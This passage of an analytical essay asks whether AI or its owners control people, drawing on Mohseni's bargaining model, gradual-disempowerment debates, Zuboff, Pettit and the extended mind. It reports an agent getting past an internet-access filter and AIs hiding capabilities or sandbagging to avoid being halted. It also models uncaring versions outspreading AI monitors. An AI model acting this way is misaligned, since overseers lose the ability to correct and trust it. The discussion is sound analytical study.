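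where $s$ measures how much they can do with a given amount of resources. Before AI, they had everything and $s$ was 1, so their well-being was about 0.63. AI raises $s$. If it makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people are as well off with a quarter of them as they used to be with all of them. The model calls this break-even share $x_h$.

The AI's output depends on its resources, its capability and whether it has human help. Maintaining the labour, institutions and infrastructure that provide this help requires a share $\bar{x}$ of the resources. If people get less than that, the AI's productivity drops to a fraction $\theta$ of its full level. $\theta$ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

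The main theorem concerns an AI that cares nothing for people. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$$

If the AI worked alone with all the resources, it would produce a fraction $\theta$ of its maximum output. If it gives people a share $x$ of the resources in return for their help, it produces $1 - x$ of the maximum, so it gains from the deal only when $x$ is smaller than $1 - \theta$. People gain only when $x$ is larger than $x_h$. If people need a quarter of the resources, and that is enough to sustain their help, no deal benefits both sides once the AI can produce three quarters of its maximum without them. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because it multiplies what the AI makes with people and what it makes alone by the same amount.

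Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with very strong bargaining power gives them only enough to keep them helping, or what they would have if negotiations failed, whichever is more. Suppose a tenth of the resources is enough to keep people working, and a breakdown in negotiations would halve their former well-being. With resources four times as productive, people accept a well-being of about 0.33, roughly half of what they had before AI, because refusing would leave them slightly worse off. This can happen even if the AI depends on them completely.

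People also have leverage if they can damage the AI's work. When the model includes this, an uncaring AI leaves people better off than before only if its dependence on them plus the damage they can do exceeds the share they need. The model measures this damage as a fraction of what the AI can produce, so the fraction shrinks as the AI grows more capable, unless people's ability to do damage grows at the same rate.

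Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI's care a weight between 0 and 1 and proves that the weight must be at least

$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

where $\kappa$ is the AI's capability and $b_H$ is people's well-being before AI. If the break-even share stays at a quarter, the minimum is about 0.80 for a capability of 10 and 0.98 for a capability of 100. These numbers depend on the units, as Mohseni warns, but the minimum approaches 1 in any units if the AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to people's.

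Care also has to survive competition between versions of the AI. Suppose that caring versions leave people a quarter of the resources, uncaring ones leave nothing, and versions spread in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch an uncaring version half the time and take away 40 per cent of its resources, it loses a fifth on average. That is less than the quarter a caring version leaves people, so the uncaring version spreads. If monitors catch it three quarters of the time, it dies out. But if the monitors are also AI systems, they get worse at catching uncaring versions as those versions spread among them. In this example, uncaring versions take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

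Another result matters more for couriers. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets no more than it would if negotiations failed, however badly the AI needs the service. This is because the groups undercut one another, as couriers do when any of them can take the job. A coalition that controls the supply can avoid this, and so can a small group that controls something scarce, such as computer chips. If only a small group benefits, people might do well on average while most of them do badly.

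### What the model assumes

The theorem shows what follows if AI stops needing people, but not that this will happen. Mohseni openly assumes that growing capability makes AI more independent and makes the damage people can do relatively smaller. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the partnership could last. The writer Noah Smith has argued that people will keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and will go where it is most valuable. Mohseni replies that people's work must be worth more than the share they need, not merely worth something. Smith allows an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, since using it for that might pay better than using it to feed people.

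The model covers AI systems without consciousness, because their "preferences" only summarise what they reliably do. It does require them to act as if they had goals of their own. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, and what matters is how much those people care about everyone else. The model therefore does not easily fit the cases in which Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to drift even though no AI is pursuing a goal.

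Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, which seems to count against the theorem. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lived inside larger cells for over a billion years. Mohseni answers that the larger cells still need them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job. Domestic animals have lasted because people control their breeding, but people who hope for a partnership with AI presumably don't want it to control them that way.

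It may also matter that a vast economy could support everyone on a tiny part of its output. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to use even that much on them. This reply works for a completely indifferent AI, but one that cared a little might well give up that much. Mohseni agrees that if people's productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the care required needn't approach the maximum. The dispute then depends on whether an AI's use for land and energy would grow faster than people's need for them falls.

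An AI that didn't need people might leave them alone, and they would then be no worse off than before it existed. Mohseni agrees, provided that the AI doesn't want what people have. If it does, it could harm them without violence by outbidding them for land and energy. Laws might prevent this, but someone has to enforce them. If AI systems enforce the laws, people depend on how much those systems care about them, and if people enforce the laws, they need enough leverage to make the AI obey.

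### Would anyone notice and stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, argues that all of humanity is unlikely to lose influence in this way unless AI is badly aligned. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest their money well, and if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The notes conclude that a few people would probably become enormously powerful while the rest lost their influence, and describe this as a serious risk too.

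Defenders of the argument reply that owners keep their property only while a state enforces their rights, and that state would no longer need most of its citizens. A pensioner who loses her pension can't replace it by working, as someone with a job can replace lost savings. Owners can also lose control while keeping legal ownership. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, though the King has no say in how much it collects or who gets it. But the example also supports the critic, because English kings lost much of their power in events that were obvious at the time, including civil war, revolution and the execution of one king.

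The critic also questions how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems obeyed them. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The critic guesses that, if researchers solve the technical alignment problem, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

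Whether such advisers would help depends on whom they serve. An AI that served a ministry might protect the ministry from its own minister, as some civil servants do. Leaders could also ignore the warning, because each feared that the others would gain by stopping later, or because they were content to be rich and powerful for the rest of their lives. And the advisers might hide their own abilities. Mohseni shows that every highly capable AI has reason to do so, whether or not it cares about people, if three conditions hold: people would halt it on discovering how capable it was, such AIs are not too common, and it would lose less by hiding than it expects to gain by continuing. Researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on tests, though that doesn't show that a model would do it to avoid being halted.

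Consumers might correct the drift even if leaders didn't, because they would still choose what to read and watch. The critic expects them to copy neighbours who are visibly flourishing rather than those whom AI has hooked on rubbish. *Memetic Capture* (2026) replies that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it, so a harmful change may feel like a change in what they want and leave them with no sense of loss to act on. Emerson made a similar observation about people who come to mind their position less.

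This reply is weaker than it seems. People often dislike the habits that their culture encourages, and the critic points out that they have strong biological reasons for not wanting to die, which advertising did not create. The reply also makes the claim hard to test. Complaints would conflict with the prediction that people fail to notice, but contentment would not confirm it, because people would be content whether the change was harmless or the harm was hidden. A test would have to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether people can still change a system when they try.

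Gradual change also gives people time, which the critic thinks they could use to study the problem as it appeared and to solve it with AI's help. The critic thinks people have more reason to prepare now for a sudden AI takeover, which might leave no chance to respond. This argument is persuasive for the early stages. Later, it depends on whether people still have the skills and alternatives to act on what they learn, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to have lost both.

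In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked for a simple scenario in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems instead of shareholders or dictators. The critic's notes contain an attempt at one. About twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. People who hand more over to slightly misaligned AI gain power relative to their neighbours, although humanity's total share shrinks. They adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as not caring what happens in twenty years, and choose AI systems that play down the danger. Careful investors keep some control for a while, but have to use the same AI to keep up.

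The critic found this version more convincing than expected. It relies on AI systems that follow their own preferences when they can get away with it, so it doesn't show that perfectly aligned AI would disempower everyone. The two sides partly mean different things by "aligned". An AI could do what its developer wanted, and handle conflicts among those wishes reasonably well, without serving humanity as a whole. If that counts as aligned, aligned AI could still contribute to people's loss of influence. The critic still thinks such AI would be much less dangerous, and adds that letting a wiser and more honest system make decisions might give people more control over their lives.

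### Strikes, riots and rival countries

Jedlička's more basic objection is that society in these scenarios "slides" without a fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opposition to AI has already begun, and Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on its use. Many of the people whose work AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the weavers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, making a single worldwide slide less likely, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and worker protections.

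These are good reasons to expect conflict, but resistance could still fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes like the screenwriters' to stop working, because a strike hurts a studio only if the studio needs writers. People can still commit sabotage when they are no longer needed, but a sufficiently capable system might withstand the damage. The case for resistance is therefore strongest now, while firms and governments still need the people who might resist.

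### How much is observation and how much is forecast

No economy or state has yet stopped needing people, so nobody has observed the step the argument depends on. The oil states and the horses are partial parallels. The resistance that Jedlička describes has happened, and models have deliberately underperformed on tests. The claims that people will permanently lose influence and that the damaging feedback will outweigh the helpful kind are forecasts.

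Some published dates make the forecast look more certain than it is. In the simulations in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), institutions take 15 to 20 years to lose the human capacity they would need to recover, or 25 to 35 years if there are rules that direct attention to important problems and ways for people to challenge decisions. The equations assume that institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow, and that human judgement weakens each time they do. The dates follow from these assumptions and are not based on data from real institutions.

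A better way to follow the process would be to measure how much institutions still need people. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people, as well as how capable the systems are. For now, people still build the chip factories, repair the power stations and lay the cables, and they could refuse to. A technician whom few others could replace therefore has real leverage, but the courier has hardly any unless the technician strikes on her behalf.

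## The view that the control belongs to the machines' owners

On the ownership view, the people who design, own and profit from a system use it to control others, much as a landlord might use a locked gate. The system, like the gate, needs no wants of its own for this. When a delivery company replaces its couriers with robots, for example, somebody at the company signs the order. Proponents of this view think that people who say machines rule us, or that institutions drift away from us, pay too little attention to whoever signs. They accept that a courier depends on the delivery app, but ask who benefits from her dependence and who could change its terms.

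### Who chose the target

Rainer Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems don't act or decide anything in a meaningful sense. He defines agency as requiring an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, the possibility of acting differently, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. An AI system has only the aims that people give it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two days because its developers built in some randomness. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator alters it, as they would any other tool. Rehak argues that calling such a system an agent diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that program or buy it.

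He gives the example of a programmer building a ride-hailing platform, who has to represent the car, the prices and the driver's rating but probably won't represent how happy the driver is, although a trade union would want to know. Similarly, someone at the courier's company decided that refusing a trip to the suburbs should lower her rating and that the data should not include her sore hands. The software would run equally well if it rewarded riders for getting home early.

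Rehak makes the same point about unemployment. He argues that people lose their jobs because managers decide that automating the work would be more profitable, not because AI takes the jobs. Describing the change as a force of nature makes it harder to hold those managers to account, and companies also gain if frightened workers accept lower pay.

Some of Rehak's claims are too strong. He denies that any AI system has an internal representation of its situation and classes all of them as tools for specific domains, which is hard to reconcile with assistants that plan a task, write the software for it and correct their own mistakes. He also defines agency as requiring conscious decision, so by his definition an AI without consciousness lacks agency however capable it becomes.

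The case against the owners would hold even if the rating software turned out to have some agency, because the company would still have installed it, chosen its target and taken the profits. A company is usually answerable for how its human managers treat the couriers, although the managers are conscious and make their own decisions.

### Zuboff on the puppet and the puppet master

Shoshana Zuboff, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, explains what the owners gain. Google at first kept records of people's searches without much idea of what to do with them, then used them to improve its search engine. At that stage, according to Zuboff, users got back all the value they created, as better search results. In 2001, under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash, Google started using the records to show people advertisements they were likely to click on.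 Its revenue rose from $86 million that year to $3.2 billion in 2004.

Zuboff uses the term *behavioural surplus* for the data a company collects about its users beyond what it needs to improve its service. In *surveillance capitalism*, companies turn this surplus into predictions of what people will do and sell the predictions to other businesses. Users supply the raw material, the predictions are the product, and the businesses that buy them are the customers.

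Competition then pushes companies from watching people towards steering them. Better predictions need more data, and later more varied data, so companies start collecting it from cars, kitchens and tone of voice as well as web searches. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it. Zuboff describes how Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players search real streets for imaginary creatures, led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. She also quotes the chief data scientist of an American drugstore chain, who said that even a small effect meant "you've made five percent of people do an action they otherwise wouldn't have done". He had an interest in making his methods sound powerful, so his remark is better evidence of what the company was trying to do than of how well it succeeded.

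Zuboff thinks companies get away with this because they depend very little on the people who depend on them. General Motors employed 735,000 people when its market value peaked in 1965. By the end of 2016, Google and Facebook were each worth more than that peak, but Google had never employed more than 75,000 people, or Facebook more than 18,000. Most users don't pay, so the companies also need them less as customers. Kulveit and colleagues forecast a similar loss of influence for people in general. Zuboff dates the loss to the early 2000s and names the firms that gained from it.

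These firms need people more than she claims, because without users they would have no data. Like the couriers, users could in principle refuse together, but a billion strangers are harder to organise.

Users, meanwhile, find it hard to leave. Zuboff cites two London scholars who studied the Nest thermostat, a product of Google's parent company. Someone who bought one and used it with its network of connected devices and apps would have to review nearly a thousand contracts. A customer who refused Nest's terms would lose the updates that keep the thermostat safe and reliable, and might get frozen pipes.

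Zuboff sums up her position by calling the economic logic "the puppet master" and technology "the puppet". In 2009, when people asked why Google kept their search histories indefinitely, its chief executive Eric Schmidt answered that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff calls this misdirection because it presents a commercial choice as a technical necessity. She says that surveillance capitalism, rather than search engines, retains the information. But surveillance capitalism is also an abstraction, and people at Google made the choice. Her essay describes the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, insisting on collecting and keeping the data, and Page opposing anything that might draw attention to it.

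### Which owner?

Krupiy (2024), in *How the Electric Toothbrush, Search Engine, Smartphone, Social Media and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Zuboff extends her claims to digital technology in general without arguing for this in detail. Krupiy contrasts her with Stephanie Sherman, who thinks that a city full of cameras and sensors need not dominate anyone, because its political effects depend on how people design the network and on the ideas behind the design. Sherman's position limits Zuboff's claim but fits the ownership view well, since it makes the designers' choices decisive.

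Krupiy's own conclusion fits this view less well. She argues that everyday devices, including electric toothbrushes that use AI, reinforce one another's effects until the power of companies can no longer be separated from that of governments. If so, it may be impossible to identify a single owner in control. Several parties can share control of a system and still be responsible for it, but each will find it easier to blame the others.

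Many businesses also rent the AI they use. Rehak compares large AI systems to nuclear power, because only rich and powerful organisations can build and run them, and others lease access while "the control remains with the owner". Victor Miller similarly depended on OpenAI when he used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and the company ended the bid by blocking his access. If the courier's company rents its dispatching software, it controls the courier but depends on an AI firm she has probably never heard of, which could raise the price or end the contract.

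### Who gains when people think AI is conscious

In *AI and the false consciousness trap*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026) argues that owners also benefit when people believe AI has a mind. He was responding to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had told the chatbot Claude that it was conscious even if it didn't know it. Varoufakis compares this claim to Dawkins's own phrase "the selfish gene", which is useful as long as nobody takes it literally, since genes spread as if they wanted to but don't want anything. He accepts that it is becoming impossible to prove that AI systems are not conscious, but says this is no reason to conclude that they are.

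Varoufakis expects assistants to know people's moods, worries and habits in detail, and their owners to use this knowledge to sell people whatever is most profitable. He predicts a cage "made of comfort, not coercion". Someone who regards the assistant as a company's machine may resent being sold to in this way, but someone who regards it as a conscious friend may welcome the advice and feel grateful to be understood.

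His other example is a law that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, plans to introduce, which would let AI systems form companies, own assets, hire staff and donate to political campaigns. Varoufakis thinks Milei's real aim is to please the people who own the systems. Such a law could also help owners avoid lawsuits, because if the courier's app were legally a company of its own, the people behind it might argue that she should sue the app instead of them.

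Varoufakis ends by arguing that if AI systems are conscious moral agents, letting companies own them amounts to legalising slavery, and if they are not, encouraging people to think they are adds to the owners' power.

The first half of the dilemma shows why companies might not want people to believe that AI is conscious. Anyone who took that belief seriously might demand that companies stop selling access to these systems, pay them, or free them. Google did not welcome Blake Lemoine's announcement that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Owners probably benefit most when people feel that an assistant is a friend but never ask what they would owe it if it were. Varoufakis also offers no evidence that people who believe an assistant is conscious follow its advice more often. They may well, but many drivers follow a satnav's directions, even wrong ones, without believing that it has feelings.

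### Pettit on power that nobody uses

People could object even to a generous owner who leaves everyone alone, for a reason given by the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. One common idea of freedom, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, is that people are free as long as nobody obstructs them. Pettit tests this idea on Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has enormous power over her but, as Prospect recounts it, he denies her nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices. Pettit thinks she is still not free, because she can do as she likes only while Torvald allows it.

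Pettit calls her condition *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other could make. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* explains that phrase to mean that the powerful party doesn't have to answer for what it does, justify it or consider the interests of the person affected. Pettit belongs to a tradition called republicanism (unrelated to the American party), which defines freedom as the absence of domination.

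This account differs from Berlin's in two ways. First, a slave whose master never gives an order is unobstructed but still dominated, and will probably try to please the master anyway. Second, not all interference dominates. Pettit gives the example of an alcoholic who is grateful to the friend who locks the drinks cabinet. Taking someone's favourite seat on the underground without knowing it's her favourite isn't interference at all in his sense, because interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices.

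The remedy is *antipower*, Pettit's term for power that the weaker party can use in return. The stronger party's kindness is not enough, because Torvald could stop being kind tomorrow.

### A company that has never interfered

Matthew Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this account to the algorithms behind advertising and social media. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring opens a private browser window because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed what he does because of what an advertising system he can't control might do, even though nobody has interfered with him.

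The example is weaker than it looks because the advertiser isn't trying to ruin the proposal. By Pettit's standard, this is closer to the lost seat on the underground than to a master and a slave. People have long hidden presents from talkative neighbours without feeling dominated by them.

The courier's case fits better. Suppose that in three years the company has never lowered her rating unfairly and has given her plenty of good jobs. It could still change the rating formula or close her account tonight without giving a reason, and she would have nobody to appeal to. So she doesn't complain on the riders' forum, and she accepts late jobs she thinks she could safely refuse. The company dominates her even if it has never interfered with her and never will. It doesn't yet control her, because nothing corrects her when she strays and she only guesses at what the company would dislike. If it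 starts lowering her rating for refusing long trips, it controls her as well as dominating her.

Hamilton often writes that algorithms dominate people, a way of speaking that Rehak objects to. Whether there can be domination without a dominator is a separate dispute, but on the ownership view the company is the dominator and the algorithm helps give it the capacity to interfere. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, two philosophers Hamilton discusses, argue that automated rule could reduce domination, because software has no will of its own and leaves officials less room for moods and prejudices. A published rule for sharing out jobs might well treat the courier better than a foreman with favourites. But if the company can rewrite the rule whenever it likes, she is still subject to the company's will. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, and require that citizens be able to challenge automated decisions.

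Hamilton argues that although people can delete their accounts, doing so often requires extreme sacrifices. Avoiding Google's collection of data through email and shared documents, he says, would mean leaving most of the internet, including for work. People who do leave also live under politicians whom the remaining users helped to elect. Hoeksema, in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, similarly distinguishes platforms' direct power over their users from the power they have by shaping the social and economic structures around them. If the courier deletes her app, the restaurants still take their orders through it.

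Hamilton accepts that television networks and newspapers had comparable power, and thinks republicans could object to them too. He also says his argument doesn't depend on whether social media actually radicalises anyone, because companies have the power to influence people whether or not they use it. He is only partly right. A company that has never tried to change users' opinions may still dominate them, but if experiments on feeds showed that it could barely change opinions when it tried, it would have little capacity to interfere with what users think. By contrast, the courier's company can certainly interfere with her, by closing her account.

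Pettit defines domination using the phrase "to the extent that", so it comes in degrees, and antipower can reduce it. Hamilton credits small measures such as Apple's setting that lets people ask an app not to track them. He also wants companies to explain their recommendations and let people override them or appeal, if necessary to a human being. Even if the company became no nicer, antipower might give the courier notice before the formula changes, a tribunal that could restore her account, or a rating she could take to a rival app.

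### When owners stopped their systems, and when they wouldn't promise to

If owners are in control, they should be able to change or stop what they own. OpenAI did so in September 2026, announcing that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the pause to incidents that summer in which the company's AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, had probed American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), drawing on OpenAI's own report, said the pause was triggered on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it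 would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It had already paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's pause is good evidence for the ownership view, because the company didn't need its agents' agreement and paused them while rivals were still competing with it. It was not in the position that Kaczynski feared, in which people depend on machines too much to switch them off.

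The pause in training is weaker evidence that owners direct everything their systems do. OpenAI had put the filter there to keep the agent off the open internet, and the agent got round it. The company could still stop the system after failing to restrain it, and it remains responsible for what the system did. But pausing training is easier than withdrawing a product that customers have come to rely on, so the pause doesn't show that owners could stop everything they have already sold.

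A decision by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests how rivals limit an owner's choices. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026 (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*; Transformer, 2026, *The end of voluntary pauses*). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether it pauses therefore depends partly on how fast other companies move, which it doesn't control.

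But nobody forced Anthropic to drop the pledge, and dropping it didn't prevent the company from pausing. In August 2026 it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Perhaps pausing for a few weeks was a much smaller sacrifice than keeping an open-ended promise. Both companies evidently had some freedom to stop, but neither case shows how long they could have done so before a rival overtook them.

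### What owners can afford

A critic of the ownership view can use these facts to argue that owners who can't afford to act otherwise are not fully in control. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers pay €5 for a delivery. The company pays the courier €3, spends €1.80 on everything else, and keeps 20 cents. Its owner would like to pay the courier €4 but would then lose 80 cents on every order. If he raises the fee to €6, customers go to a rival that still charges €5. He owns the app and can close it down, but he can't pay her more and stay in business. Butler's mill owner was in much the same position when his neighbours bought new looms.

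Zuboff's account supports this objection more than she seems to intend. Her puppet master is an economic logic, not a person, and she writes that surveillance capitalism is "compelled by economic imperatives". If the owners have to obey these imperatives, they look like puppets too. Emerson's remark about two parties who are both controlled by the relation between them would then apply to the owners and their users.

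Whether the delivery company could afford the courier's extra euro depends on its other costs, however. If it spent only 50 cents per order on everything else, it would keep €1.50 and could pay her the euro out of profit. Hamilton cites newspaper reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejected changes that might have limited inflammatory posts on Facebook because he feared they would hurt the business. Losing some profit is very different from going bankrupt, and owners have an interest in confusing the two. The critic's argument is therefore strongest for firms with close rivals and thin margins, and weakest for the giant firms that Zuboff mostly writes about.

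Defenders of the ownership view can also answer that laws change what owners can afford. If a law required every delivery company in town to pay €4, they would all have to raise their fees, and the owner who wanted to pay more would no longer lose his customers to a cheaper rival, though some people would cook at home instead. An agreement among companies could have the same effect if each could check that the others were keeping to it.

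Zuboff draws mainly on historical examples. American industrialists also once said that competition left them no choice, and workers and customers organised until legislators changed the rules for all industrialists. General Motors accepted unions and collective bargaining and remained enormously profitable for decades. Zuboff argues that people can constrain or even outlaw surveillance capitalism because people made it. Hamilton points to the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which limit how much data large platforms can accumulate and require them to do more to police their content, and to the American law forcing the sale of TikTok. These laws show that governments can bind powerful owners, though governments still have to enforce them.

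The difficulty returns when the rivals are in different countries. A town can set the pay for deliveries because nobody can deliver a hot meal from abroad, but an AI company can lose to a foreign competitor that its own government's laws don't reach. Its government may then hesitate for the same reason the company did. Hamilton concludes that people need institutions above the level of the state, modeled on the European Union, and Krupiy calls for international treaties. Until such institutions or treaties exist, the owners of AI companies have a better excuse than the owner of the courier's app, because the town council could require him to pay her more next month.

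## The view that relying on a tool is not being controlled by it

In Butler's *Erewhon*, one writer seriously tries to answer the treatise against machines. He agrees that people live largely by means of machines but sees nothing sinister in this. He calls man "a machinate mammal". Other animals keep all their limbs on their bodies, but people leave many of theirs lying about and pick them up as needed. A spade lengthens a digger's forearm, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and a man's memory "goes in his pocket-book". On this view, a spade no more rules the man who digs with it than his arm does.

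Butler made this writer as absurd as his opponent, and in the novel he loses the debate. The writer ranks people by horse-power and thinks that only millionaires have a full set of limbs. His example of a train also raises a difficulty for his view. He describes the train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once, but the passengers only buy tickets, while the railway company owns the train and decides where it goes. Someone who relies on her own spade is therefore in a different position from someone who relies on a train, even if neither could manage without it.

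### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, defended a more careful version of the idea. They argued that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. (A footnote lists them "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so Andy Clark was the more convinced.)

Clark and Chalmers give the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head, but about a third of a second with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players use the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to move it into place. If an implant in the brain turned the shapes, we would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

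In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. He can consult it easily, rarely acts without doing so, and trusts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief requires that.

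The philosopher Brie Gertler calls the claim about beliefs the more contentious part of the argument in "The Extended Mind". One can accept that a calculator takes part in a calculation without accepting that a belief can exist on paper in someone's pocket. The more modest claim about calculation is enough for the question of control, because if a tool is part of how a person thinks, she can do more with it than without it.

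Otto depends heavily on his notebook in Emerson's sense, because he has a great deal at stake and hardly any alternatives. Yet the notebook doesn't control him, because it contains only what he put there and does nothing when he ignores it. When Clark and Chalmers write that the parts of a system like Otto and his notebook "jointly govern behaviour", they mean that the notebook guides Otto as Inga's memory guides her. They also point out that much ordinary thinking, such as retrieving a memory, is not conscious, so a notebook can play its part without experiencing anything.

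### When somebody else can write in it

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody had tampered with, and leave the question open. Suppose a shopkeeper on 51st Street changes the museum's address so that Otto walks past his window. If Otto doesn't come in, the shopkeeper keeps changing entries until Otto is a regular customer. The shopkeeper now controls part of what Otto does, which is easy because Otto trusts the notebook without thinking. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Their theory therefore gives reason both to welcome useful tools and to worry about who can alter them.

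In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers doubted that the internet would count as part of most people's minds, because few people used it or trusted it enough. An AI assistant on a phone comes closer to counting. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, Clark said that outside information counts if it is "properly integrated" with what the brain knows, and that people will routinely extend their minds with personalised AI. According to New Scientist, he thinks extending the mind is neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people become vulnerable if the services they rely on stop working.

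An assistant also differs from Otto's notebook in that it gives people answers they have never seen before, whereas Otto had already accepted everything in the notebook. Its developer can change how it answers overnight. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that generative AI can help shape a person's intentions as well as extend what she can do. It uses writing and drawing as examples, and lists unequal "generative power" among the risks. Suppose the courier wants to send her landlord an angry complaint and an assistant drafts a polite request instead. The assistant has helped her to think if she reads the draft and decides that politeness will work better, but if she sends whatever it drafts, it has partly determined what she asks for.

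Clark has answered a related worry by saying that extended thinking is still "organism centered", meaning that a living person remains at its core. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this by proposing "human-extended machine cognition", in which people become parts of a machine's thinking. The courier's app might be an example. In the Erewhonian writer's terms, she would be one of its limbs, since the software works out who should deliver which meal and she makes the delivery. She also tells the app when a restaurant has closed early.

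The reversal doesn't establish that the app controls her. A violinist in an orchestra is also part of something larger than herself, but how freely she plays depends on the conductor and her contract. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes whether a tool is part of one person's mind from how people and tools divide a piece of work. Neither question is about who sets the aim of the work, which matters most for control.

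### Farms, sewers and doctors

People also depend on things nobody considers extensions of their minds. A city dweller relies on farms she has never visited, sewers she never thinks about and doctors whose reasoning she can't follow. If the sewers failed for a month, she would miss them far more than her phone. But sewers don't control her, so heavy dependence alone can't amount to control.

This argument works against anyone who infers control from need alone, as Butler sometimes did. It doesn't show that phones leave people free. Dependence becomes control only if something also steers the person towards an outcome and corrects her when she strays. The courier's app does both, but sewers do neither. They block up if people pour fat down the sink, but they don't detect who did it and penalise that person.

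Control in this sense isn't always objectionable. A satnav directs a driver to an address and works out a new route whenever she misses a turning, so by the definition used here, it controls her route. But she chose the address and can change it. She is using the satnav to control herself, much as people use alarm clocks. The courier can't change her app's target, because the company chose it.

The comparison with sewers also leaves out how much work it took to make them safe to depend on. A water company that could cut off anyone who criticised it would have great power over its customers, and on Pettit's account it would dominate them even if it never cut anyone off. In England, the law forbids water companies to disconnect homes over unpaid bills. Doctors can lose their licences, and farmers have to compete with each other. People can therefore depend heavily on something and remain free,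 as long as they can stop others from using that dependence against them. The courier has better protection against her water company than against the company that assigns her jobs.

### Who decides what a technology becomes

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society has to adapt to it. Most historians and sociologists of technology reject this view and hold that society shapes technology, as the historian G. Pascal Zachary explains in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). These scholars find that inventions have several sources, that their development could have taken a different path at many points, and that different groups negotiate over the result.

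The bicycle is a common example of how users shape a technology. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked machines with an enormous front wheel, which were fast but dangerous. Many other people wanted a safer way to get about. Manufacturers tried various designs, and by the 1890s the low "safety" bicycle, the ancestor of the modern bicycle, had largely replaced the high one. This outcome depended partly on who wanted to ride and why, not on mechanics alone.

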